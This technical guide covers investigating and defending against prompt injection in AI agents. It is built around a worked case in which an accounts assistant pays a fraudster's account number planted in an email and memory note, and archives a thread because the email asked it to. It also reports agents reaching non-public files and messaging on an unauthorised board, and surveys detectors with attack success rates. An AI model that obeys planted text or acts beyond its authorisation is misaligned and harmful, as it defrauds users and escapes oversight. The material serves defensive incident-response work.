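The bank should return a signed receipt. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a package of such evidence that an outsider can check later without access to either system. The package can prove who wrote a message, that the recipient acknowledged it, and whether the sender had permission. It does not reconstruct what happened inside either agent, so the company would still need its own input lists to explain why its agent chose account B. A signature also doesn't prove that the origin label is true, so the bank should treat the label as the company's claim.

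*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a system that checks the requesting agent separately from the source of its authority. In a simulated healthcare reimbursement process with four parties, the system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack or misuse. It failed the remaining test because it did not check whether an agent was passing on more authority than it should.

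### How long a label should last

The safest rule is never to remove a label automatically. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it. The paper's reason is that no general method can decide whether the text influenced the agent.

Memory then spreads the labels from run to run. Suppose 10% of runs read something new from an outsider, and every run also retrieves three notes from the previous round and writes one. If $u_n$ is the share of untrusted notes after round $n$, then

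$$u_{n+1} = 1 - 0.9\,(1-u_n)^3.$$

Starting from a clean memory, the share is 10% after one round, 34% after two, 75% after three and 99% after four. By then the label no longer distinguishes P6 from any other note, which is usually called label creep.

Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in contexts that also contained untrusted text. A rule that judged the whole context allowed none of them. Checking each parameter separately allowed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The per-parameter check depends on good labels for each field. *Causality Laundering* (2026) notes that it has no advantage if every field inherits the label of the whole tool result.

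The alternative is to let someone clear a label after checking the value. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that, like FIDES, gives the main agent only references to untrusted text. Before the system releases a value, a person or a checking model must approve it on a screen that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The system logs each decision. For P6, the clerk would see account B next to the email it came from, and could call Northfield before approving it.

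But one wrong approval can have lasting effects, because an approval in PerMIT applies to a value and a tool, not to a particular task or date. The agent could therefore use account B in later payments without asking again. PerMIT can also share memories between users, and an entry with enough approvals needs no further checks. Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of promoting a malicious entry falls as the community grows, but only under explicit assumptions, including about the reviewers' accuracy.

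A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the lineage separate from the label that restricts the agent. Parent links take little space and don't block any actions, so the company can keep them as long as the memory or anything derived from it exists. The label can be narrower, and a logged check can clear it. If the clerk approves account B by mistake, the agent may pay it, but an investigator can still follow `note-88` back to P0 and find out who approved the number.

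## Investigating an incident step by step

Suppose that on 23 November 2026, a week after the payment, Northfield asks why its invoice is unpaid. The clerk checks the bank's records and sees that the money went to an account that isn't Northfield's. The investigation then takes ten steps, each of which requires a decision.

| Step | Decision | Northfield case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent and freeze the evidence | Which tools and agents to switch off | `send_money`, for every agent that shares the assistant's mail or memory |
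| 2. Fix the harmful call | Does a tool call match the transfer? | Yes, T3; T4 also needs explaining |
| 3. Recover its input list | Does the rebuilt input match the saved hash? | Yes |
| 4. Match its arguments | Where had account B appeared? | In P4 and P6, but not in the user's request |
| 5. Replay without the candidates | Does the call become rarer? | T3 only without both; T4 without P4 |
| 6. Trace P6 to its origin | What had the agent read when it wrote the note? | P0, an earlier email from P4's sender |
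| 7. Search forward | Which other runs read the text, and what did they do? | 9 of 1,200 runs read it; 2 paid account B |
| 8. Remove the text | Can the agent still reach a copy? | Mailbox, search index and memory cleared |
| 9. Revoke credentials | What could the agent have used or exposed? | Bank and mail credentials replaced |
| 10. Verify by replay | Does the agent still pay account B? | Not in 300 replays |

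The steps can overlap. Once the evidence is safe, one person can search for other affected runs while another sets up the replays.

### Stopping the agent before the cause is certain

Replays may take days to set up, and the assistant may pay its next invoice within the hour. Northfield's question rules out a change of bank, but the company still can't tell whether the user typed account B, the model made a mistake or an outsider planted the number. Any of these could lead to a second payment. If $p$ is the chance of another bad payment during the investigation, $L$ the likely loss and $C$ the cost of paying invoices by hand, the company should stop the payments when

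$$pL > C.$$

With a 5% chance of losing $20,000, waiting costs $1,000 on average, which is probably more than a few hours of a clerk's time would cost. The company can also switch a tool back on in minutes, while the bank may never recover the money.

The delay has varied widely in recent incidents. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the agency responsible heard about it 84 days later. Attribution can also come after the response has begun. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to it four days later.

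Stopping the agent includes cancelling whatever it has queued, as Goli recommends. `send_money` accepts a date, so a payment scheduled for next week could still go out after the company switches the tool off.

The main risk of acting quickly is destroying evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends making forensic copies before containment in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). This is essential before any measure that changes the evidence. For example, the framework lists resetting the agent's memory as a way to contain an incident, but doing that before copying could delete P6 and the record of how it got there. Switching off `send_money` changes nothing the investigators need, so it shouldn't wait for the copying to finish.

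To freeze the evidence, the company should:

- pause automatic deletion, and any process that merges or rewrites notes in memory
- copy the traces, the passage store, the search index, the mailboxes and every version of the agent's notes
- compare the log's latest hash with the copy that an outside party holds
- ask the model provider to keep its copy, since under a 30-day limit the text from the run of 9 November would disappear on 9 December

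### From the transfer back to the email

The investigators should begin with the bank's record, because the assistant reported only that it paid the invoice. They look for a tool call with the same recipient, amount and time. If none matches, either the recorder missed the call or someone used the bank credential without the agent, and searching the agent's passages may be a waste of time. Here the transfer matches T3. They then read the rest of the run for anything else the user didn't ask for, and find T4.

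Identifying the harmful call is harder when several agents share the work. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of agents that approve a payment together, where scattered logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused an error. Investigators can start with the call that moved the money and work back through each handoff.

Next they rebuild the input to M3, the model call behind T3, and compare its hash with the saved one. If the hashes match, they can trust a search of that input for account B's number. The number appears in P4 and P6, so those two passages are the candidates to test by replay. If it had appeared only in the user's request, or nowhere in the input, there would be no passage to test. T4's arguments don't help identify a source, so for that call they look for any text about archiving and find it only in P4.

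After the replays, the investigators follow the stored link from P6 to `note-88` back to P0. They can stop there because an outsider wrote P0. A note or summary by one of the company's agents would have its own sources to trace.

### Finding every other run that read the text

The assistant may have been using the planted account number for some time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that very few security organisations have documented how to respond when they discover that attackers have been exploiting an AI assistant for three weeks.

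The company searches the 1,200 runs its assistants completed from 9 November, when P0 arrived, to 22 November. A passage gets a new identifier each time it enters a run, so the investigators search the input lists for P4's hash and for any version of `note-88`. They find at least one of the two in nine runs. In two of these, the assistant paid account B, first in the original run and again on 19 November for another Northfield invoice. The second invoice wasn't due yet, so Northfield hadn't complained.

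The other seven runs may have done nothing harmful, but the investigators need to check what each one did afterwards. If a run saved a note, wrote a summary or sent a message to another agent, the account number may have spread further. The search therefore has to repeat:

$$R_j = \{\, r : L(r) \cap S_j \neq \varnothing \,\}, \qquad S_{j+1} = S_j \cup W(R_j)$$

Here $S_0$ contains P0, P4 and `note-88`, and $L(r)$ is everything that run $r$ read. $R_j$ is the set of runs that read anything in $S_j$, and $W(R_j)$ is the text those runs wrote after reading it. The search ends when a round adds no new text. Including P0 matters because the run that wrote the note read P0 but neither P4 nor P6, so it isn't one of the nine runs.

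This search will return many harmless notes, which the investigators can filter by account number. It can also miss reworded copies of the emails, because their hashes are different. As a check, the investigators can search every `send_money` call for account B. A third payment would mean that the account number reached that run by a route the first search missed.

The search also has to cover messages between agents. According to Goli, an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. An investigator who searched only emails and stored notes would have missed all of them.

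### Removing the text and restarting the agent

The company should remove the emails from the mailboxes first, then from the search index, and then from memory. If it cleaned the index first, the next synchronisation with the mailbox could put P4 back. The company has to check archived mail too, because T4 moved P4 out of the inbox. It should also close any open conversations that contain the text, since the model receives that text again with every new message. The evidence copies stay in separate storage that no working agent can read.

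To clean up the assistant's memory, the company can delete `note-88` and anything derived from it, or restore the whole memory to its state before 9 November. Deleting individual notes keeps everything useful that the assistant has saved since then, but it depends on complete records of where each note came from. If those records have gaps, restoring the older version is safer.

The company should replace the assistant's credentials even though the attacker never needed the company's password. The assistant held bank and mail credentials while following an outsider's text, and one of the nine runs could have exposed them. The company should list every credential the assistant could use, replace each one, and confirm that the old one no longer works. Cline's unauthorised release happened because Cline had revoked the wrong credential. Guidance from CSC, the Isle of Man government's cyber security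 centre, also recommends reducing permissions at this point. For instance, the new bank credential could allow payments only to accounts in the supplier register. If there are signs that someone has stolen a credential, the company should revoke it in step 1.

The final replays should start from the user's request and use copies of the cleaned mailbox, index and memory, with a simulated bank. Replaying the recorded input would prove nothing, because it still contains P4 and P6. If none of $n$ replays pays account B, the true rate could still be as high as

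$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 replays. It is also worth searching the cleaned stores for any remaining copy of account B's number.

A clean result shows only that this attack is gone. A new email with a different account number could work just as well, so the company should restart the agent in stages, as CSC advises. It could first read mail without making payments, then make payments with a person's approval.

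### When the input list is missing or the replays fail

If M3 has no input list, the next model call, M4, may have one. If the agent only adds to its input, M4's list begins with everything M3 received. Otherwise, the investigators can look for the full request at a gateway or the model provider, or rebuild it from the user's request, the tool results and the notes as they stood at 10:02 on 16 November. A saved hash of the original request would show whether the rebuilt version matches exactly. Without that hash, they should label each passage as reconstructed and say that the text was available to the agent, but not that the model read it.

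Replays can fail because the provider has retired the model or because the payment doesn't recur. The company should still remove every passage that contains account B, because it already knows that the account isn't Northfield's. It can delete P4 and P6 without proof that either one influenced the model, but it needs that proof before it reports them as the cause.

Sometimes investigators have only the application's source code and a rough log of what the agent did. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool for this situation. Origin finds the compromise entry point, the line of code where malicious content first entered the application.

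### Tracing an attack to a line of code with Origin

One of the incidents in the November 2026 paper involves GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports. It produced a report with false information after someone had poisoned a document in its knowledge base. The log ruled out a model error and manipulated web pages, but it didn't record which function had loaded the document. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. Using the log to exclude irrelevant parts of the program still left 1,518, and checking them all by hand would have taken hours. The call that had loaded the document was `loader.load()`, a name that has no obvious connection to a knowledge base.

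Origin builds a graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the program's variables, with an edge wherever data can pass from one to another. The upper layer contains the program's functions, sorted by the work they do for the agent:

- receiving requests and other input
- planning and acting, including calls to the model and to websites
- reading and writing memory or a knowledge base
- assembling the prompt
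- unknown, mostly utility functions

Edges between the layers connect each function to the variables it uses, so an investigator can ask about the agent's actions and get answers in terms of the code.

Origin requires developers to label the functions that exchange data with outside sources or internal stores. These made up 2.4% to 8.9% of the functions in the five applications tested. Origin then classifies the rest by using fixed rules to trace data from the labelled functions.

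For GPT-Researcher, the investigator first queried all paths from the knowledge base, through the prompt, to an action, and the result contained 135 functions. The harm was a false PDF report, so the investigator looked for functions that write files and found `write_md_to_pdf`. Only a few functions load documents, and the user had said that the knowledge base was stored locally, which pointed to `loader.load()`. A second query for paths from `loader.load()` to `write_md_to_pdf` returned four, including the one the malicious text had taken.

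Cai, Kim and Liu tested Origin on eight incidents in the five applications. In each, the investigator ended up with only the correct candidate. The first query cut the number of variables to inspect by 64–94%. Three existing code-analysis tools failed to confirm the path in nearly every case, even when the researchers gave them the correct entry point.

These results are promising, but they come from only eight incidents. The researchers also added one of the sorting rules after their case studies showed a need for it, so the rules were partly fitted to the test cases. The sorting is only moderately accurate, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88, so the investigator still relies partly on their own judgement.

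Origin is also designed for applications with a fixed workflow, in which the program's code decides the next step. It excludes agents like the accounts assistant, where the model decides, because the source code doesn't show which tool the model will choose. There is a partial exception when the malicious text enters before the agent's loop begins and does its harm after the loop ends. This happened with SWE-agent, a coding agent that followed hidden instructions in a GitHub issue.

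Even if Origin worked on the accounts assistant, it would probably point to the line that runs `search_mail`, which returned both the newsletter and the fraudulent email. To identify the email, the investigator would still need a record of what that line returned during the run. Origin's answer would at least show the developers where to add that record for next time.

### Wording the findings

An investigator's report should let a bank or an insurer see which statements come from the records and which are inferences. The finding for T3 could read:

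At 10:02:24 UTC on 16 November 2026, the accounts assistant paid the Northfield invoice to account B, which does not belong to Northfield. The user's request contained no account number. Account B's number appeared in two texts the model had received: an email from an unverified sender (P4) and a note in the assistant's memory (P6). The assistant wrote the note in an earlier run, after reading an email (P0) from the same sender that contained the number. In replays, the assistant paid account B 18 times out of 20 with both texts present and once out of 20 with both removed. The two texts very probably led to the payment. The evidence does not show which of them the assistant relied on in the original run, or who wrote the emails.

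The finding for T4 has stronger evidence for a single passage, but a gap in the explanation:

The assistant then archived mail thread 17, although the user had not asked it to. P4 contained a request to archive the thread after payment. The assistant archived the thread in 19 of 20 replays with P4 and in none of 20 without it, so P4 very probably led to the archiving. The request in P4 is the likely reason, but the replays do not establish this, because removing P4 also removed the thread number the assistant needed.

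Another 20 replays, with only the request deleted from P4, could close that gap. For T3, the claim that P4 caused the payment would be too strong, because the assistant usually paid account B even without P4. Neither finding shows that the assistant was trying to hide the email. It may just have done what the email asked, and the evidence doesn't show why P4's author wanted the thread archived.

The sentence about the user's request is supported only because the company saved the request. If the request were lost, investigators would have to report that nobody could check the sentence, even if another document quoted what the user supposedly asked for. Similarly, without M3's input list, they could report only that P4 was in the mailbox and P6 in memory at the time of the payment. Yun and colleagues make the same distinction between an observed absence and missing information.

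Each statement should also name the record behind it, so that a reader can check it.

### Published guidance for responding to agent incidents

Official guidance for this kind of incident is still incomplete, and the main US guide to incident response doesn't yet have a version for AI. In a NIST presentation on 14 May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) was still asking which incidents would justify new guidance.

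The newest official document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The document lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The procedure here fits the response stage, which covers collecting evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity, and the recovery stage, which calls for organisations to verify containment before an agent resumes work.

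However, the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it defines an incident as an action that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. The Northfield payment falls outside this definition if P4 was an attack, but might fall within it if the model chose the wrong account by itself. The company would have to attribute the payment before knowing whether the definition applied, so it is better to follow the practical advice from the start. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

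CoSAI's framework is closer to the Northfield case. It includes sample response plans for prompt injection and for attacks on an agent's memory. The steps in the memory plan are to isolate the affected session, alert the security team, analyse the suspicious entry, and delete or relabel it. The plan doesn't include a search for other runs that had already used the entry, so a company that followed it exactly could miss the payment of 19 November.

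CoSAI's evidence list covers much of what the procedure needs, but not the links between records:

| The investigator needs to | CoSAI's list includes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the model's input | System and user prompts, retrieved documents | Each passage's position, author and hash |
| Connect T3 to M3 | Tool calls, trace and session identifiers | The model call that requested each tool call |
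| Replay the call | Model version, parameters, raw outputs | A copy of the mailbox and files as they were at the time |
| Trace P6 to P0 | The state of the vector database | What the agent had read when it wrote each note |
| Find other affected runs | Retrieved documents, session identifiers | A way to recognise the same text in different runs |

The framework also lists evidence that the Northfield investigators don't need, such as response times, confidence scores and copies of the model's weights. These are useful for other incidents the framework covers, such as model theft and training data poisoning.

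Goli comes closer to asking for the missing links, recommending a record of where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, which agent used it, whether it entered memory and whether it influenced a decision. A program can't record whether an input influenced a decision.

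## Using attribution in live monitoring

Attribution records, which explain a harmful tool call afterwards, can also be used to alert a security team while the agent is running or to block the call before it takes effect. Most security teams monitor their other systems through a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across a company and raises alerts, so the agent's tool calls should be logged there too.

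### Sending tool calls to a SIEM

A full trace is too large and too private for a SIEM, where many analysts can search everything. It is better for the program around the model to send one short event per tool call and leave the passages in their own store. The program can first search the input list for each important argument, as an investigator would, and put the result in the event. For T3, it might send this:

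```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-16T10:02:24Z",
  "agent": "accounts-assistant",
  "user": "accounts clerk",
  "credential": "bank-service-07",
  "run": "run-0412",
  "trace_id": "0af7...",
  "tool_call": "T3",
  "tool": "send_money",
  "recipient": "account B",
  "recipient_in_request": false,
  "recipient_found_in": [
    {"passage": "P4", "origin": "mailbox", "trust": "external"},
    {"passage": "P6", "origin": "agent memory", "trust": "unknown"}
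  ]
}
```

The standard event formats don't yet have a place for the last two fields. In the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format, OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* records a tool call as an "API Activity" event with the agent as the actor, but puts the arguments under `unmapped`, a heading for details without a standard field. OCSF 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. According to *Future Proofing the Foundation for AI Ready Security Operations*, the profile covers token use and the roles in a conversation. Microsoft's schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM, has fields for the agent, user, model, tool and session, but no dedicated field for a tool's arguments or where they came from. A company can put these in the schema's general `AdditionalFields`, but its detection rules will then depend on field names it invented.

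Other logs can answer questions that the agent's own events can't.

| Log | Join on | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | User, credential, time | Did the clerk start this run, and from a familiar device? |
| Mail gateway | Message identifier of P4 | Who else received the email? |
| Network | Agent's host, time | Did the agent connect to an address that no tool call explains? |
| Endpoint | Host, process, time | Did the agent's program start other programs? |
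| Bank | Recipient, amount, time | Did the transfer go through? |

A shared trace identifier is the most reliable way to join an agent's trace to network and endpoint logs, but ordinary logs rarely contain one. Matching by host and time can go wrong when clocks differ by a few seconds or several agents share a server. Giving each agent its own credential and process removes most of the ambiguity.

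### What an alert should show

An analyst may have only a few minutes for each alert, so it should contain the facts needed for a decision. For T3, it could read:

> **This payment is on hold.** The clerk asked the accounts assistant to pay the Northfield invoice but gave no account number. The assistant tried to pay account B, which appears in an email from an unverified sender (P4) and in the assistant's own note (P6). The last payment to Northfield went to account A (P2).

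The alert shows where the number appeared, but not whether the email caused the payment, because nobody has run any replays yet. It should link to both passages, displayed as plain text. It should also give the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, because an analyst who calls the phone number in a fraudulent email may reach the fraudster.

### Three detection rules

A single event rarely shows much, so Levine and colleagues built rules at Datadog that connect events in the same session, such as a prompt flagged for attempted data theft and a tool result containing a credential. They treat a match as a lead, since it doesn't prove that any data left the company. They also advise against raising a security alert just because an agent's costs or token use went up.

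Every rule will flag some harmless activity, and it helps to record which kinds. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), for example, notes that documentation chatbots may reveal their list of tools on purpose and so trigger a rule that detects this.

The first rule concerns payments:

```
IF   the tool is send_money
AND  the recipient is not in the user's request
AND  the recipient is not in any internal passage
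AND  the recipient is in an external or unknown passage
THEN hold the payment and alert
```

This rule would have stopped T3. A narrower rule, for recipients that occur only in outside emails, would have missed it because account B was also in the assistant's own note. The broader rule will flag the first invoice from every new supplier and every genuine change of bank. It won't flag a payment to account A, which is in the company's payment records. An account number that appears nowhere in the input needs a separate rule, since the model may have made it up.

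The second rule concerns memory:

```
IF   the agent writes a note to its memory
AND  the note contains an account number
AND  that number is only in external or unknown passages
THEN save the note as unapproved and alert
```

It would have flagged `note-88` on 9 November, a week before the payment. It will also flag an assistant that correctly notes a new supplier's bank details. Extending it to phone numbers and postal addresses would probably produce too many alerts, because assistants routinely save these.

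The third rule concerns data leaving the company:

```
IF   a tool result contains a password, an access key
     or restricted personal data
AND  a later tool call or answer in the same run
     contains an outside address
AND  that address is not in the user's request
     or on the approved list
THEN block the call or answer and alert
```

Some matches are harmless, such as when an agent sends a payslip to an employee's new accountant or a helpdesk agent emails customers their own details. The rule also has to check where an address finally leads, because the EchoLeak attack went through an approved Teams service.

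None of these rules would detect T4, whose only argument is a thread number.

### Why most alerts are false

Hijacked calls are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents make $N$ calls a day, of which $h$ are hijacked. If the detector catches a share $d$ of the hijacked calls and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

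$$\frac{d\,h}{d\,h + f\,(N-h)}.$$

With 100,000 calls, 10 hijacked, 95% detection and 1% false alarms, there are 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. The company could instead check only the 2,000 calls that can do serious harm, such as payments and messages to outsiders. If these include all 10 hijacked calls, the result is much better:

| | All calls | Consequential calls |
|---|---|---|
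| Calls checked per day | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | 999.9 | 19.9 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 32% |
| Analysts' time, at 10 minutes each | 168 hours | 5 hours |

Getting the same benefit by improving the detector would be hard. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02% for a third of the alerts on all 100,000 calls to be real.

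The example depends on two assumptions that may not hold. First, it assumes the 2,000 calls include every hijacked one. Writing a note seems harmless, so a company might leave it off the list and miss the call that created `note-88`. Second, the false-alarm rate may be higher for consequential calls, because payments and messages often need details from outside text. At 5%, the company would get about 100 false alerts a day.

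### AttriGuard: rerunning the call with weakened text

AttriGuard, published in March 2026, tests whether an agent would still make a call if outside text could inform it but no longer instruct it. Before each tool call:

1. A helper model rewrites the newest tool results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so "archive this thread" might become "the email says that the thread should be archived".
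2. The agent's own model receives the user's request, the agent's real earlier actions and the rewritten results, and proposes its next calls again.
3. The program compares the two proposals. If the rerun doesn't use the same tool, the program blocks the call. If the tool and arguments both match, it runs the call. If only the arguments differ, another model reads the user's request and both versions, and decides.
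4. A blocked call returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent carries on.

He and colleagues define the quantity they want to measure as the control effect of outside text on a call $c$:

$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log P(c \mid H_t) - \log P(c \mid H_t^{(0)})$$

Here $H_t$ is the real context and $H_t^{(0)}$ is the same context with the outside text weakened so that it can't steer the agent. This resembles a leave-one-out score, but it weakens all the outside text at once instead of deleting one piece. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call reappears in a single rerun. One rerun is fast enough for live use but much noisier than the 20 replays an investigator might run.

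In the Northfield run, AttriGuard would probably block T4, because an email that only reports that someone wants archiving done gives the assistant little reason to archive anything. It might well allow T3, because the rewritten email would still list account B as Northfield's, and the rerun could produce the same payment. The program would also have to rewrite notes retrieved from memory, since AttriGuard's algorithm covers only tool results.

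He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and 882 attack cases. They left out tasks that hand a decision entirely to outside text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". The table gives the results for two of the models. The rates under attack are averages over four kinds of attack, but the researchers measured time and tokens under only one of the four:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash: without / with AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B: without / with AttriGuard |
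|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% / 0% | 15.5% / 0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 57.6% / 67.4% | 59.8% / 54.4% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 42.7% / 52.3% | 47.7% / 48.0% |
| Seconds per task | 11.5 / 32.4 | 14.2 / 41.2 |
| Input tokens per task | 11,924 / 12,804 | 22,770 / 45,419 |

A check that only blocks calls shouldn't help an agent complete tasks when there is no attack, so Gemini's improvement may come from chance or from AttriGuard's extra instruction about grouping calls. The token counts exclude the helper models. Gemini's count hardly rises because the agent doesn't use tokens carrying out attacks that are blocked.

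The zeros also apply only to fixed attack texts. When simulated attackers could revise their text up to 200 times, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, even with AttriGuard on its strictest setting. Success rates against the other defences in that test ranged from 25% to 82%.

### Depending on outside text is often legitimate

An agent asked to pay Alice may need to look up her account number. The payment then depends on a tool result, even though the user chose the recipient. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests how well influence measures handle this, using 24 cases in which the action stays the same and only the source of one value changes, from the user's request to a legitimate tool.

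The first score tested was modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence that compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text. Moving the value, a harmless change, made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, it moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A threshold set to avoid all false alarms caught only 25% of the unauthorised calls with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

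Ahad and colleagues then tested AttriGuard on matched authorised and unauthorised calls. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, but this difference could be due to chance. The unauthorised calls were more likely to match the rerun exactly, which let them pass without review. T3 could get through in the same way. Among the calls that did reach the reviewing model, it blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones.

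The researchers built these cases to be difficult, so the percentages don't predict error rates in ordinary use. AttriGuard did better in a live test on 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it.

### Agent-Sentry: comparing a call with past runs

Agent-Sentry, also from March 2026, doesn't rerun anything. The agent reports where it got each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Three checks follow, and each handles only the calls that the one before it couldn't decide:

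1. **Pattern:** A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The program allows the call below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and passes anything in between to the next check.
2. **Known values:** The program allows the call if its sensitive values appeared in earlier legitimate runs and came from a trusted source this time.
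3. **Intent:** A language model compares the call with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources. It should allow a value from ordinary content, such as the body of a bill, and block one from a passage that gives orders.

*Agent-Sentry* reports results on a new set of 5,380 saved runs from seven agents. The system blocked 96.8% of the successful attacks and allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, so the average delay was 0.07 seconds per run. Because these were saved runs, the 96.4% measures how often Agent-Sentry didn't interrupt a legitimate run, not how often an agent completed its task.

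Agent-Sentry stopped 0.6% of the office agent's legitimate runs, 2.1% of the banking agent's and 8.2% of the GitHub agent's, which often needs values from text that outsiders wrote. On 670 runs based on the original tasks in AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, a classifier trained only on the new set blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. The paper's abstract reports 94.3% and 95.1% for these benchmarks, but those figures come from a version with fixed rules, which the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. On runs held back from fitting, those rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs.

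For T3, the second check would find that the company had never paid account B and would pass the payment to the language model. The email presents the number as an ordinary business detail, so the model might allow the payment. The paper mentions a similar weakness with fake invoices that look genuine. Retraining on recent runs is also risky. If the company had added the unnoticed fraud of 16 November to its legitimate examples, account B would have been a known value by the second payment on 19 November.

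The agent's reports about its sources can be wrong too. Agent-Sentry checks them against the original text in some cases, and a company with complete lists of the agent's inputs could do this for every copied value.

### A stronger result from November 2026

The best recent results come from a system, described in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, November 2026), that decides in advance where each sensitive value may come from. Before the agent has seen any outside text, a language model reads the user's request and turns it into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, an allowed source for every sensitive argument, and usually a maximum number of uses. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. If the agent needs a step that the list omits, a separate model can approve it.

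For "pay the Northfield invoice", the permission might allow one payment to an account number found in the invoice file. The invoice contains account A, so a payment to that account would pass, but T3 would fail because it pays a different account. T4 has no permission, so it would go to the separate model. A payment to an account number in a forged invoice could still pass the check.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%, and completed tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a timing test on 200 tasks, the average rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times as long, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. AttriGuard also stopped every AgentDojo attack in Li and colleagues' tests, but ToolFence did better on the other three benchmarks:

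| Attack, with Qwen3-max | No defence | AttriGuard | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected tool results and poisoned memory (ASB) | 40.2% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| Malicious tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

These are the developers' own tests. Even so, nearly three in ten of the attacks that unfolded over many steps succeeded against ToolFence.

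### Block, ask or alert afterwards

The right response to a suspicious call depends on how often such calls are legitimate and whether the company can reverse them.

| Response | Best for | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Harmful calls with little legitimate use | Sending a password to an unlisted address | The agent may not finish the task |
| Ask a person | Calls that are often legitimate but hard to reverse | Paying a new account | The call waits, and someone spends a few minutes on it |
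| Alert afterwards | Calls the company can easily reverse | Archiving a mail thread | An analyst checks a harmless call |

In the example with 2,000 consequential calls, blocking every flagged call would stop about 20 legitimate calls a day. Asking a person to review the flagged calls would take about five hours of work. Alerting someone afterwards would let all the harmful calls go ahead, which is acceptable when a call archives a thread but not when it makes a payment.

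Blocking a legitimate call can make the agent's task fail rather than just delay it briefly. In Ahad and colleagues' live test, AttriGuard blocked nine authorised actions when outside text conflicted with the user's request, and the agent failed to do what the user wanted in all nine runs. When AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent recovered and completed the right one in 12 of 13 runs. In the version they tested, a block could also make the program skip the check on the agent's next calls, and 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked. A company should therefore confirm that its checks continue after a block.

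Asking a person to approve tool calls works only if the requests are rare and specific. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. A clerk can properly check 30 requests a day if each shows the account number and where that number came from, but can't check 1,000. Attackers may also write text to mislead the person or model reviewing a call, so the reviewer should see facts from the program's records rather than the agent's explanation.

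### Whether restricting the agent makes attribution unnecessary

Some security engineers would argue that an agent should never be able to make a dangerous call, so a company shouldn't need to work out why it made one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) takes this approach. It assumes an attacker may fully control the model, and uses fixed policies, human approval and tracking of untrusted data to stop any action the user's request doesn't authorise.

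This argument is largely right for the Northfield payment. A bank credential that can pay only accounts in the supplier register would have stopped T3 without any analysis of the email. FIDES and CaMeL apply the same principle more generally. A company should set such limits first, since they work even when a detector fails.

But effective restrictions often need attribution. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studied attacks that alter the user's task instead of replacing it. DRIFT and Progent, two defences that restrict agents, blocked at most 9.7% of the altered calls, and only checks on individual arguments were effective. In ToolFence, removing the checks on where arguments came from raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0% with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB.

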